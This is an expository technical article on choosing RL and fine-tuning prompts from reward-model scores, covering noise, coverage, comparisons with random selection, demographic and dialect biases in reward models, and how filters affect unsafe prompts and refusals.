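A second scorer can separate some noise from real variance. If two reward models score the same responses on the same scale and their errors are independent, the covariance of their scores estimates the true variance, because the errors cancel on average. For the two prompts above, the covariance would be 0.01 for P and 0.03 for Q, which ranks them correctly. Any constant offset in a model's scores for a prompt also cancels. The estimate is noisy with only a few responses, and it fails when both models make the same mistakes, as they may if they were trained on similar data.

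Ensembles, which average several scorers, have the same weakness. If each of $k$ scorers has an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

Averaging five scorers with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2 and raises the mean true value of the top 10% from 1.24 to 1.60. If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance falls only to 0.6 and the mean true value rises to 1.39. Practical gains can be smaller still. In a test by Frick and colleagues, an ensemble of language-model judges agreed with 68.6% of human votes, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the scorers share about particular topics or groups of people.

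When answers can be checked, verifiers provide an independent test of a reward model's scores. Gui and colleagues used correct labels on half of their prompts to decide how many responses a reward model could safely choose from, then tested that limit on the other half. Accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points in the six failing coding cases and by 0.9 points over all 65 cases. The labels were essential because the spread of the scores alone was a poor guide to which cases needed a limit. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good a guide as their new measure. A developer selecting prompts could similarly check a sample of the top-scoring ones and lower the threshold if they are no better than average.

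A learned reward model sometimes provides better training rewards than a verifier. Using PPO on one set of school mathematics problems, Zhang, Shen and colleagues got 84.1% with a learned reward model and 82.1% with a verifier that compared final answers. Verifiers may be most dependable for auditing the prompt selection and the final policy.

Human judgement is the best available check for open-ended prompts. Frick and colleagues trained the same model separately with each of nine well-regarded reward models and collected 12,190 user votes. Four of the nine trained models scored no higher than the model they started from. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories correlated with the trained model's rating at up to 0.80, so spot checks should cover every major kind of prompt, not only the most common. They should also include dropped prompts, to find good ones that the filter removed.

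A small check gives only a rough answer. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen kept prompts and find 15% to be poor, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 new questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points. They also tested shrinkage, which reduced the gap between the winners' average estimated lead and their lead on new questions from 5.0 points to within 0.6. Better estimates didn't reliably produce better instructions, though. Over complete runs, neither a rule based on shrinkage nor one that confirmed each winner on separate questions beat accepting whatever scored higher.

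The most direct way to test whether selection was worthwhile despite the score's errors is to compare it with training on a random set of the same size. Using this control, Guo and colleagues found that selecting for preference variance gained as little as 0.2 points in one comparison and as much as 3.4 in another. The two policies need the same amount of training, and the judge that evaluates them should have played no part in the selection. Several random draws are better than one, because a single unrepresentative draw could easily hide a difference of this size.

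## Effects on diversity and coverage

A random subset keeps roughly the same mix of subjects as the pool it came from, but selecting by score shifts the mix toward subjects that score well. If a reward model scores answers to coding questions lower than essays, a "highest mean" rule will select mostly essay prompts from a balanced pool, even if nobody intended to train on less code.

Prompt diversity is how much the kept prompts differ from one another, while coverage is how closely they match the range and proportions of the pool. If 90% of a pool is code, keeping ten prompts from each of 50 subjects gives a diverse set with poor coverage, because code falls to 2%. Response diversity is how much the trained model's answers to one prompt vary, and it can be very low even when the training prompts are very diverse.

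### How selection changes the objective

Let $J_x(\pi)$ be what the policy earns on prompt $x$, including any penalty for drift. Training on a whole pool of $N$ prompts maximises the plain average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x J_x(\pi)$$

If a selection rule keeps prompt $x$ with probability $w(x)$, training on the kept prompts instead maximises, for a large pool, approximately

$$\frac{\sum_x w(x)\,J_x(\pi)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

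A filter may weight prompts in a way the developer never chose. For example, a filter might sample four responses to each prompt and drop the prompt if all four pass or all four fail. It then keeps a prompt with pass rate $p$ with probability $1-p^4-(1-p)^4$, which is 0.88 at $p=0.5$ and 0.34 at $p=0.1$. Prompts with a 10% pass rate therefore get about 40% of the weight of prompts with a 50% pass rate.

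Dividing each kept prompt's term by $w(x)$ corrects this on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x\ \text{kept}} \frac{J_x(\pi)}{w(x)}\Big] = \sum_{x:\,w(x)>0} w(x)\,\frac{J_x(\pi)}{w(x)} = \sum_{x:\,w(x)>0} J_x(\pi)$$

Suppose a pool has 500 essay prompts and 500 coding prompts, and the rule keeps essay prompts with probability 0.8 and coding prompts with probability 0.2. The kept set has 400 essay prompts and 100 coding prompts. Weighting each essay prompt by 1.25 and each coding prompt by 5 restores the balance, but the 100 coding prompts then carry half the total weight. The 500 weighted prompts are only as informative as 320 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

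The correction fails where $w(x)$ is zero, because reweighting can't restore a prompt that was removed. A fixed score threshold is the extreme case. Once the scores are known, every $w(x)$ is either 0 or 1, so all the kept prompts get the same weight and the correction can't make up for the removed ones.

Dynamic sampling discards all-pass and all-fail groups only for the current step, so their prompts can return later. A filter that runs once before training removes such prompts permanently, including hard ones that the policy would later have learned to solve some of the time.

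Restoring the pool's average is also worthwhile only if the pool is a good target. Raw WildChat contains many poor prompts, and exact reweighting would restore their full influence.

### A measure of coverage

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measure coverage by comparing how the pool and the kept set spread over clusters. They run every training example through the language model before fine-tuning and take its internal representation at the last token. The k-means algorithm then sorts these representations into $k$ clusters. Let $P(j)$ be the share of the pool in cluster $j$, $Q(j)$ the share of the kept set, and $M = (P+Q)/2$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

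$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\ln\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\ln\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}$$

The divergence is zero when the shares match exactly, and higher values mean worse coverage. For the essays and code above, $P$ is 50:50, $Q$ is 80:20 and $M$ is 65:35. The first sum is 0.047 and the second is 0.054, so the divergence is about 0.05 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the rule had dropped all the code, the divergence would have been 0.22.

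The result depends on the number of clusters, so Pandia and colleagues average over many values of $k$ and ten random seeds. A more basic limitation is that the measure counts the loss of a cluster of junk the same as the loss of a cluster of chemistry questions.

### Random selection against difficulty scores

Pandia and colleagues used this measure to explain a disappointing result for difficulty scores. They tested five of them in supervised fine-tuning:

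- perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the stored answer badly
- confidence, the average probability the model gives that answer over several passes through the data
- variability, how much that probability changes between passes
- variance of gradients, a similar measure based on the model's gradients
- PVI, which measures how much the question helps the model predict the answer

For each score, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B were fine-tuned on subsets containing the hardest 1% to 75% of examples from three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and common sense.

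Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best method. It also had the lowest divergence in every setting. For each of the six combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy across methods and subset sizes was between −0.71 and −0.90.

These correlations probably overstate the role of coverage, because subset size affects both quantities. A set containing 75% of the pool can diverge from it by at most about 0.10, while a 1% set can reach 0.67. Larger sets also tend to give higher accuracy. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if coverage made no difference at a given size. Pandia and colleagues leave the question of causation to future work.

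They tested coverage more directly by selecting for it alone. They made as many clusters as they wanted examples and drew one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice sets this did about as well as random selection, as one would expect if random selection already covers a narrow pool well. They then tried 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public mixture that spans many domains, with OLMo 2 7B. The benchmarks test knowledge (MMLU), multi-step reasoning (BBH) and coding (HumanEval).

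| Selection | MMLU, 5% kept | MMLU, 25% | BBH, 5% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 5% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per cluster | 62.6 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| Random | 61.2 | 61.7 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Confidence | 61.6 | 62.1 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Variability | 61.8 | 61.9 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| Perplexity | 61.0 | 61.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
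| Variance of gradients | 59.6 | 61.2 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| All data | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Across all five subset sizes, from 1% to 25%, the cluster method beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost three. Its average lead was under one point on each benchmark. That is a decent result for such a simple method, but the paper goes too far when it claims that the method outperforms all the others on this mixture. Random selection was nearly five points ahead on coding at the 5% subset size, and two difficulty scores did better on BBH.

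The coding results are the best evidence that selecting by difficulty can leave too little data on a subject. With a quarter of the data, selecting by any of the four difficulty scores gave coding scores of 29.5 to 32.3, well below the 37.5 from random selection. With 1% of the data, selecting by variability or perplexity also gave BBH scores of only 7.5 and 11.5, respectively, compared with 47.4 for random selection. No subset came close to the coding score from the full data, so even training on a representative quarter reduced coding performance.

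### What carries over to reward models

These scores all measure how the language model being trained handles a stored answer, and none comes from a reward model. Each rule keeps one extreme of the range. The finding that random selection is hard to beat therefore may not hold for selection by mean reward, reward gaps or reward variance. The multiple-choice sets were also clean, so a filter had little to remove.

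The mechanism should carry over, though. If a score's average differs between subjects, keeping only the top-ranked prompts will change the mix of subjects. Reward scores do differ between subjects, which is why Shen and colleagues had to normalise theirs within each domain. A prompt offset shared by a whole subject would also change the mix, even if the policy answered that subject well.

Rules based on reward variance avoid the offset but can still change the mix of prompts. *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that kept a prompt only if four sampled responses received at least two different rewards. It removed 74% of the mathematics prompts and 44% of those about images. If the pool had contained equal numbers of each, mathematics would have fallen from half of the total to 32%. The filter saved an estimated 2,688 GPU-hours, so few developers would want to drop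 it to preserve the mix, but they could rebalance the prompts afterwards.

### Other comparisons with random selection

Several larger studies have also found random selection hard to beat, again mostly in supervised fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) selected 10,000 examples from over a million in OpenHermes 2.5 and from more than 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They tested six methods on two models and compared each with five random draws.

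No method was significantly better than random selection, but the significance test used only a handful of benchmark scores per method, so it could easily have missed a real gain. Counting wins against the random draws is more informative. A method no better than random selection has a one-in-six chance of beating all five draws, so about four such wins would be expected in 24 comparisons, and there were five. In ten of the 24, the method did worse than every random draw, so selecting by these scores often made results worse.

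Average scores differed by up to 2.4 points between random draws, which is more than many of the gains that papers on selection report.

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) reached a similar conclusion across several data sets, subset sizes and benchmarks, and also found that selection can cost more than fine-tuning on everything. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the methods that did best on average with small subsets lost much of their advantage with larger ones.

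Some selection methods beat random selection. In an experiment by Ivison and colleagues with 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million, four of six methods did worse than a random draw balanced across data sources, which averaged 47.5. But selecting examples similar to the target tasks, and taking turns between tasks so that each got a share, averaged 50.9, ahead of the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture at 49.5. IFD, which ranks all examples on one difficulty score, averaged 35.7. It scored higher than balanced random selection on AlpacaEval (57.4, compared with 43.2) but much lower on SQuAD, a reading test (17.0, compared with 87.9), so a developer who checked only AlpacaEval would have missed the loss.

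Selection has done better in reinforcement learning, where ARCUS and dynamic sampling both beat random selection. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) scores prompts using the model's attention heads, without sampling responses, and beat random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three mathematics benchmarks. Surprisingly, the best prompts were the tenth that engaged the "reasoning" heads least. The experiments used only Qwen2.5-Math models, which can learn a great deal from just 32 prompts, so the result may not apply to other models.

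### When a lost cluster is noise

RIP removed whole clusters of WildChat prompts and still improved on the unfiltered data by a wide margin, which makes it the main counterexample to the idea that coverage matters most. Yu and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, a filter that skips a prompt if the kept set already has enough prompts with the same topic tags. This did worse than no filter on AlpacaEval 2, but slightly better on Arena-Hard and WildBench. Choosing for diversity gained almost nothing on their validation set, where the tag filter scored 0.1797 to 0.1831 depending on its settings and a random 10,000 prompts scored 0.1820.

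One likely reason is that selecting for diversity favors unusual prompts, and many unusual prompts in a raw pool are junk. This is less of a problem in clean data like Tülu 3.

The clusters that RIP removed are a mixed bag. Yu and colleagues describe these four, which make up about 11% of the 20,000 prompts:

| Cluster | Prompts | Why the filter removed most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of film scripts with no instruction | 804 | Short, low-scoring rejected responses |
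| Requests for a very short reply to a chat message | 646 | Short, low-scoring rejected responses |
| Comic stories about fictional characters | 466 | The policy was reluctant to write them |
| Excerpts from stories with no instruction | 279 | Short, low-scoring rejected responses |

The script fragments and story excerpts are noise, since nobody can tell what the user wanted. The chat replies are clear requests, but a good answer to them is short, so a rule that requires long rejected responses will remove them however well the policy does. The comic stories are also clear requests, at least where the policy had no good reason to refuse. Filtering on the reward gap removed other clear requests, including some of a cluster of 237 short questions about software and programming.

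RIP also removed nearly all the unsafe prompts, which made up 12% of the pool. A prompt counted as unsafe if GPT-4 declined it at least once in three attempts. Yu and colleagues suggest that removing these prompts could make the trained model safer, but they did not test the trained models' safety. The removal could also make the model less safe, because the model is not trained at this stage to refuse such requests.

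When selection removes a whole cluster of prompts, the cluster may be noise, with no answers worth learning, or a subject that users will keep asking about. Reading 20 prompts from each missing cluster would be enough to tell which in most cases. For technical subjects, comparing the pass rates of a weak and a strong model can also help. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a filter that does this. It drops prompts that the strong model consistently fails, which are often ambiguous or wrongly labelled, but may keep hard prompts that the strong model can solve. In science, where the verifier was noisier, the filter required the strong model's pass rate to be at least 0.5 higher than the weak model's. That probably removes more noise, but it also removes hard questions on which the strong model has only a small lead.

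The final check is how well the trained model performs on each subject, and RIP does well on broad subjects. On WildBench, the 8B model scored 56.7 on creative tasks after training on the filtered prompts, compared with 51.8 for the unfiltered ones, and 41.4 on coding, compared with 37.1. Losing some stories and coding questions evidently did no harm at that level. But the benchmark questions are hard and carefully chosen, and none of the three benchmarks is designed to test whether a model can write a two-line chat reply. With the AlpaGasus filter, losing coding examples did seem to matter.

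### Quotas by domain

The simplest remedy is to fix how many prompts each domain contributes and use the score only to rank prompts within a domain. An offset shared by a whole domain then doesn't affect selection, because coding prompts, for example, are ranked only against other coding prompts. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* describes a version of this. Half of the mathematics pool was combinatorics, so after filtering by pass rate, the developers sampled equally from number theory, combinatorics, algebra and geometry. They then cut the coding set to the same size as the mathematics set.

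Giving each data source an equal share moves the data away from the pool's proportions. Ivison and colleagues measured the effect by comparing random draws with and without equal quotas for each source. On the Tülu 2 pool, which two sources dominate, quotas raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.5. On the Tülu 3 pool the averages were nearly the same, at 74.7 and 74.6, but coding rose from 76.4 to 87.2 and school mathematics fell from 81.2 to 76.0. Matching the pool's proportions is therefore not always the right aim, particularly when they reflect which data sets were easy to collect.

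A quota can also force a developer to keep poor prompts. The difficulty filter in *PRISM* (2026) left 19,000 prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in science and only 7,000 in coding. To equalise the domains, the developers topped up science and coding with randomly chosen prompts that their filtering model had failed in all 16 attempts. Another model may be able to solve some of these, but many would provide no learning signal for GRPO. The unbalanced mix had already produced strong gains on all the reasoning benchmarks, so the imbalance was apparently not a serious problem.

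### Sampling from clusters

When prompts have no domain labels, clusters can be used instead. Pandia and colleagues took one prompt from each cluster, which gives each prompt a keep probability of one divided by the size of its cluster. No prompt has a probability of zero, so reweighting remains possible. But a cluster of ten prompts contributes as many prompts as a cluster of a thousand, even if all ten are garbled.

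Researchers can use a score to choose which prompt to take from each cluster. Xia and colleagues tested this on OpenHermes 2.5 with four quality scores, and the table shows the average over their benchmarks.

| Score | Qwen2, top scores overall | Qwen2, top scores within clusters | Llama 3, top scores overall | Llama 3, top scores within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 57.2 | 47.6 | 52.5 |
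| LESS (similarity of gradients) | 55.5 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 54.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| SelectIT (self-rated quality) | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 51.6 |

Clustering helped most where selecting by score had hurt results the most. Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality, but random selection averaged 58.1 for Qwen2 and 53.0 for Llama 3, better than every entry in the table. Clustering reduced the harm from selecting by these scores, but the results were still worse than random selection. Pandia and colleagues similarly found that taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster was no better than taking one at random, and sometimes worse.

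Combining clustering with a better score can be worthwhile. Xia and colleagues also chose examples by length within each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's size. For Llama 3, this gave 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, higher than any random draw, but for Qwen2 it was no better than random.

In reinforcement learning, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, combine coverage with pass rates. They describe each mathematics problem by how strongly it activates 256 clusters of features inside the model, with labels such as "polynomial-root algebra". Features that are common among problems the model fails get extra weight, and so do problems with a pass rate near one half. If $\phi_i$ is the resulting list of numbers for problem $i$, the method repeatedly adds the problem with the largest gain

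$$\log\big(1 + \phi_i^\top A^{-1}\phi_i\big), \qquad A = \lambda I + \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} \phi_j\phi_j^\top$$

The matrix $A$ records which directions the kept problems already cover, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. In one dimension with $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 1$, the first problem has a gain of 0.69, an exact copy has a gain of 0.41, and another copy has a gain of 0.29. A problem on an unrelated topic would have a gain of 0.69, so the method would choose it over another copy, whereas ranking by a single score would keep all three copies.

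IRDS beat the strongest competing method by 3.9 and 4.0 points on two Qwen models and by 0.5 on a Llama model. However, it relies on a verifier to estimate pass rates. A developer with only a reward model could try replacing the pass-rate weights with reward variance.

### A random share and reweighting

A developer can also reserve part of the set for random prompts. Suppose the developer needs 10,000 prompts from a pool of 100,000, and takes 8,000 by score and 2,000 at random from the remaining 92,000. If a subject has 5,000 prompts and none score high enough to be selected, about 109 of them would still enter the set at random. That may be enough to stop the policy from forgetting the subject, and the developer can use the random prompts to check what selection by score leaves out.

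There is little direct evidence on how large the random share should be. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports lower test loss with a "Score+Random" strategy than with purely random selection, although the gain was small when the training pool and the test data came from the same source. The comparison covers the whole strategy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the random part.

The random share also makes exact reweighting possible, but this is rarely worthwhile. Each of the 2,000 random prompts would need a weight of 46, and together they would account for 92% of the total weight. The 10,000 prompts would then be about as informative as 2,360 equally weighted ones, which is hardly better than using the random 2,000 alone. Exact reweighting makes more sense when the keep probabilities differ by a factor of two or three, as with the four-response filter. When they differ more, capping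 the weights is a reasonable compromise because it restores some of the lost subject's influence without letting a few prompts dominate.

### Diversity of responses

Even with good prompt coverage, reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics problems and compared their responses during training with the same number of responses from the original models. The models in training solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer than the original models. They also produced fewer distinct final answers, even on problems they had never solved.

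An unsolved problem has no reward gradient, so if training on one problem had no effect on others, the model would keep trying as many different answers to the unsolved problem as before. Instead it tries fewer, so the narrowing must spread from the solved problems. By the same logic, leaving a prompt out of training doesn't preserve the variety of the model's answers to it.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of diversity to the training objective, which lets the policy concentrate on a few correct answers and ignore the others. They used a family of alternative objectives to train models to write formal proofs. Some objectives raised the chance that the first attempt would succeed, while others raised the chance that at least one of 256 attempts would. Because the loss of diversity came from the objective rather than the prompts,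 choosing different prompts is unlikely to prevent it completely.

Prompt selection has some effect on the diversity of responses. In the Sokoban experiments by Wang and colleagues, keeping high-variance prompts lowered response entropy from about 2.8 to 1.6, while filtering on total reward raised it to 4.2. The variance filter had the better success rate, and both filters made the model's reasoning depend more on the particular prompt, so lower entropy was not a sign of failure here. The effect can also differ between subjects within one training run, as it did for creative writing and mathematics with Pre-PPO.

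## Biases and hidden traits passed on by the scoring model

If a reward model underrates one group's questions, selection can remove those questions from the training set without anyone deciding to exclude them. The number removed depends on the selection rule and on whether the bias affects every response to a prompt or only some. Selection can also give the trained model a trait, such as agreeing too readily with users, even if no single selected example shows it.

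### From a biased score to a gap in the data

Suppose a reward model takes off 0.3 points for something unrelated to quality, such as dialect. The table shows what this does to prompt B from the running example.

| Responses with the penalty | Scores | Mean reward | Reward variance | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| All four | −0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
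| The two best | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| The two worst | −0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 1.1 |

A penalty that applies equally to every response to a prompt is a prompt offset, so it lowers the mean reward but doesn't change the variance or the gap. This is likely when something in the prompt triggers the bias, for instance when a user writes in a dialect and the policy always answers in standard English. If the policy sometimes answers in the user's dialect, the penalty may apply only to those answers, which changes all three measures. The variance shrinks if the dialect answers are the good ones and grows if they are the bad ones.

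"Highest mean" therefore puts the prompt at a disadvantage in both cases. A uniform penalty doesn't affect "highest variance", but a partial one can make it drop a useful prompt or keep one whose answers differ only in dialect. Both kinds of penalty can affect RIP because it uses the worst response's score as well as the gap.

### The same answer under two prompts

In October 2026, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta published a direct test of the uniform kind of bias in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. They used 1,737 pairs for which the answer should be the same either way, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model from the Skywork-V2 series scored every response under both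 versions of its prompt. The researchers counted only responses without demographic words, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

| | White minus black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in reward | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Average size of the difference, ignoring its sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Comparisons that favoured the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference, responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
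| Average difference, responses written for the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

Demir and colleagues use the last two rows to split the effect into two parts. The average of the two rows is a constant preference of about 0.24 points for white and male prompts. Half the difference between them is the bonus a response gets under the prompt it was written for, which is 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender.

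The constant preference cancels in GRPO and would also cancel in reward variance and the reward gap. The bonus is harder to remove because it depends on what a response contains. It rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender even when neither is relevant. After ordinary GRPO with this reward model, the policy's reward on other prompts rose, but so did its bias on DiscrimEval, a test of yes/no decisions about people.

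A shift of 0.24 points affects prompt selection more when mean rewards vary less between prompts. Suppose each group contributes half the pool, their questions are equally good, and mean rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. If one group's scores are 0.24 points too low, it makes up 45% of the top half, 40% of the top tenth and 34% of the top hundredth. With a standard deviation of four points, it would still make up 47% of the top tenth. A reward model's bias may therefore do little harm when the filter is lenient, even if it would matter under a strict filter.

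The test covers one reward model and two contrasts. Its prompts state race or gender outright, often because a language model added the description. Most real prompts probably don't, so the effect on an ordinary prompt pool could be much smaller. Still, the result agrees with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that demographic words can arbitrarily shift a prompt's scores.

One of the corrections that Demir and colleagues tried for training could also be useful for selection. They scored each response under both versions of the prompt, swapped any demographic words in the response to match, and averaged the two scores. If the versions have offsets $c(x)$ and $c(x')$, each then gets the same offset:

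$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[c(x) + c(x')\big]$$

The offset would favor neither version in a ranking by mean reward. The correction doubles the number of responses to score, and the word-swapping rules miss indirect cues such as names. In training, the correction also led the policy to add whole paragraphs of irrelevant demographic commentary. Demir and colleagues suspect that such text scores well under both prompts. They did not use the correction to select prompts.

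### Dialect in prompts and responses

Dialect is a more realistic source of bias than an explicit label, since it can appear in anything a user writes. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They translated 1,843 RewardBench examples, each containing a prompt, a better response and a worse one, entirely into the dialect, using rules that its speakers had helped validate.

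After translation, every reward model was less accurate at picking the better response. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, with drops ranging from one to seven, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. In one example, the prompt was a request for a partner's phone PIN. The reward model correctly preferred a refusal before translation, but afterwards it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

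All 17 models also gave the translated responses lower scores than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But Mire and colleagues got mixed results with 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions. Six reward models gave significantly higher scores to mainstream English, nine to African American Language, and two showed no clear difference. The large effects may therefore be partly due to awkward machine translation. In an earlier validation of some of the translation rules, students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of the output at only 3 out of 5. The tweets are also an imperfect test, because they had no prompts and are very different from a chatbot's answers.

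These experiments mostly change the dialect of the responses. In prompt selection, the user's dialect appears in the prompt and the policy writes the responses, so the effect of changing only the prompt matters more. In August 2026, Elle's *The Dialect Tax* tested this effect with ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to two versions of a reasoning problem, one in standard American English and one in African American English.

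| Task | Average difference in reward, standard minus African American English |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Eight of the ten reward models had a significant overall preference for one dialect, but every model scored standard English higher on some tasks and African American English higher on others. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The averages combine reward models with different score scales, so their signs are more informative than their sizes. Within one family of reward models, the average difference was +0.41 for a version built on a base language model and −0.19 for one built on the same model after instruction tuning.

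Because the response is the same in both cases, these differences act as prompt offsets. A "highest mean" rule could drop too many African American English prompts about algorithms and too few about planning, so no single correction for dialect would work across a mixed pool. The offsets would not affect rules based on reward variance or the reward gap.

RIP would be more likely to drop prompts in African American Language if the policy sometimes answered them in dialect. For such prompts, all 17 reward models tested by Mire and colleagues preferred a response in mainstream English to the same response in dialect, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A prompt that drew both kinds of answer would therefore tend to have a lower worst score and a wider gap between its best and worst scores. These results come from machine-translated data, so the real effect may be smaller.

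### Whose opinions score well

Bias can also concern what a response says. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with American survey data on 493 opinion questions, broken down into 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer $a$ to a question $q$, and a softmax turned the scores into proportions:

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{r(q,a')}}$$

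The model was better aligned with a group when these proportions were closer to that group's survey answers. An offset shared by all answers to a question also cancels out here.

The level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On a second data set, of conversations between people and chatbots, alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The order of the groups by alignment was more consistent across reward models. On the survey questions, the rank correlation between reward models averaged 0.67 over all groups. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. Alignment was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

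Part of this pattern could come from the method, because the softmax depends on the scale of the scores. If two answers score 0.1 points apart, the softmax gives them 52% and 48%. Multiplying the scores by ten changes that to 73% and 27%. A reward model with a narrow range of scores would therefore give nearly equal percentages to all answers and match whichever groups are most evenly divided. That might explain some of the differences between models and some of their agreement about groups.

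If the preferences are real, they could affect selection on contested questions. When a policy answers a prompt by arguing sometimes for one side and sometimes for the other, a scorer that favours one side would give the answers a wide spread of scores. The "highest variance" rule would keep that prompt, and training would then push the policy towards the favoured side. A narrow-gap rule would tend to drop the prompt. This is a prediction from how the rules work, since the study measured opinions and didn't select any prompts.

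### Counting whose prompts a filter drops

These studies show that reward models can treat groups differently. None of them ran a filter on a real pool of prompts and counted which groups' prompts it dropped, so they don't show how large the resulting gap in the training data is.

A developer could do a basic audit without much difficulty by running a dialect classifier on the pool and comparing the share of prompts kept from each dialect. Mire and colleagues used an existing classifier to estimate how much African American Language preference data sets contain, and found very little of it. If a filter keeps 23% of prompts, as RIP did, and the audit covers 500 prompts in each dialect, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so only a difference of more than about five points would be clear. A rare dialect may not have 500 prompts in the pool.

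Keep rates might differ because the reward model adds an offset to the scores of prompts in the dialect, because it judges the answers to them less accurately, or because the policy answers them worse. In tests by Elle, rewriting reasoning problems in African American English lowered language models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, more than random typing errors or translation into other languages did. If the policy does answer these prompts worse, the low scores would be accurate, but dropping the prompts would remove the practice that the policy needs most.

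Scoring the same answer under both versions of a prompt, as in *The Dialect Tax*, would measure how much the dialect alone shifts the score. A verifier or human reviewers could then check whether the policy's own answers to the dialect prompts are worse. If they are, a quota for dialect prompts makes more sense than correcting the scores.

### Unsafe prompts and refusals

Selection can change what a model learns about refusing dangerous requests, even if the developer never intended to filter for safety. RIP removed every WildChat prompt that GPT-4 had declined to answer. Yu and colleagues found that either rule about the rejected response alone removed almost all of these unsafe prompts, while the gap rule left many.

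| Filter | Unsafe prompts remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 12.27% |
| Small gap | 8.07% |
| High-scoring rejected response | 0.04% |
| Long rejected response | 0.02% |
| All three (RIP) | 0.00% |

The rejected responses to unsafe prompts were typically short and low-scoring, as expected of refusals. With 64 responses per prompt, even a policy that refuses 5% of the time will almost always produce at least one refusal, which can become the rejected response if the reward model scores it low. The same process can remove borderline requests that deserve an answer from the training set.

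If the policy doesn't practice refusing at this stage, it could keep the refusal habits it learned earlier, or lose some of them as training rewards long, helpful answers to everything else. But keeping the prompts that RIP removed could have been worse. If their short rejected responses were mostly refusals, DPO on the unfiltered prompts would have trained the policy *not* to refuse, so RIP may have protected it from bad preference pairs.

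Selecting for preference variance can favour unsafe prompts, such as the hacking question that Guo and colleagues give as an example. A prompt that the policy always refuses in much the same way has low variance, so this method tends to keep the unsafe prompts on which the policy is inconsistent. These prompts are the best for teaching refusal if the reward model scores refusals higher, but the most damaging if it scores harmful instructions higher.

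Developers can't assume the reward model's preference is correct. WildReward, for example, usually scored correct refusals too low until its developers corrected the training labels.

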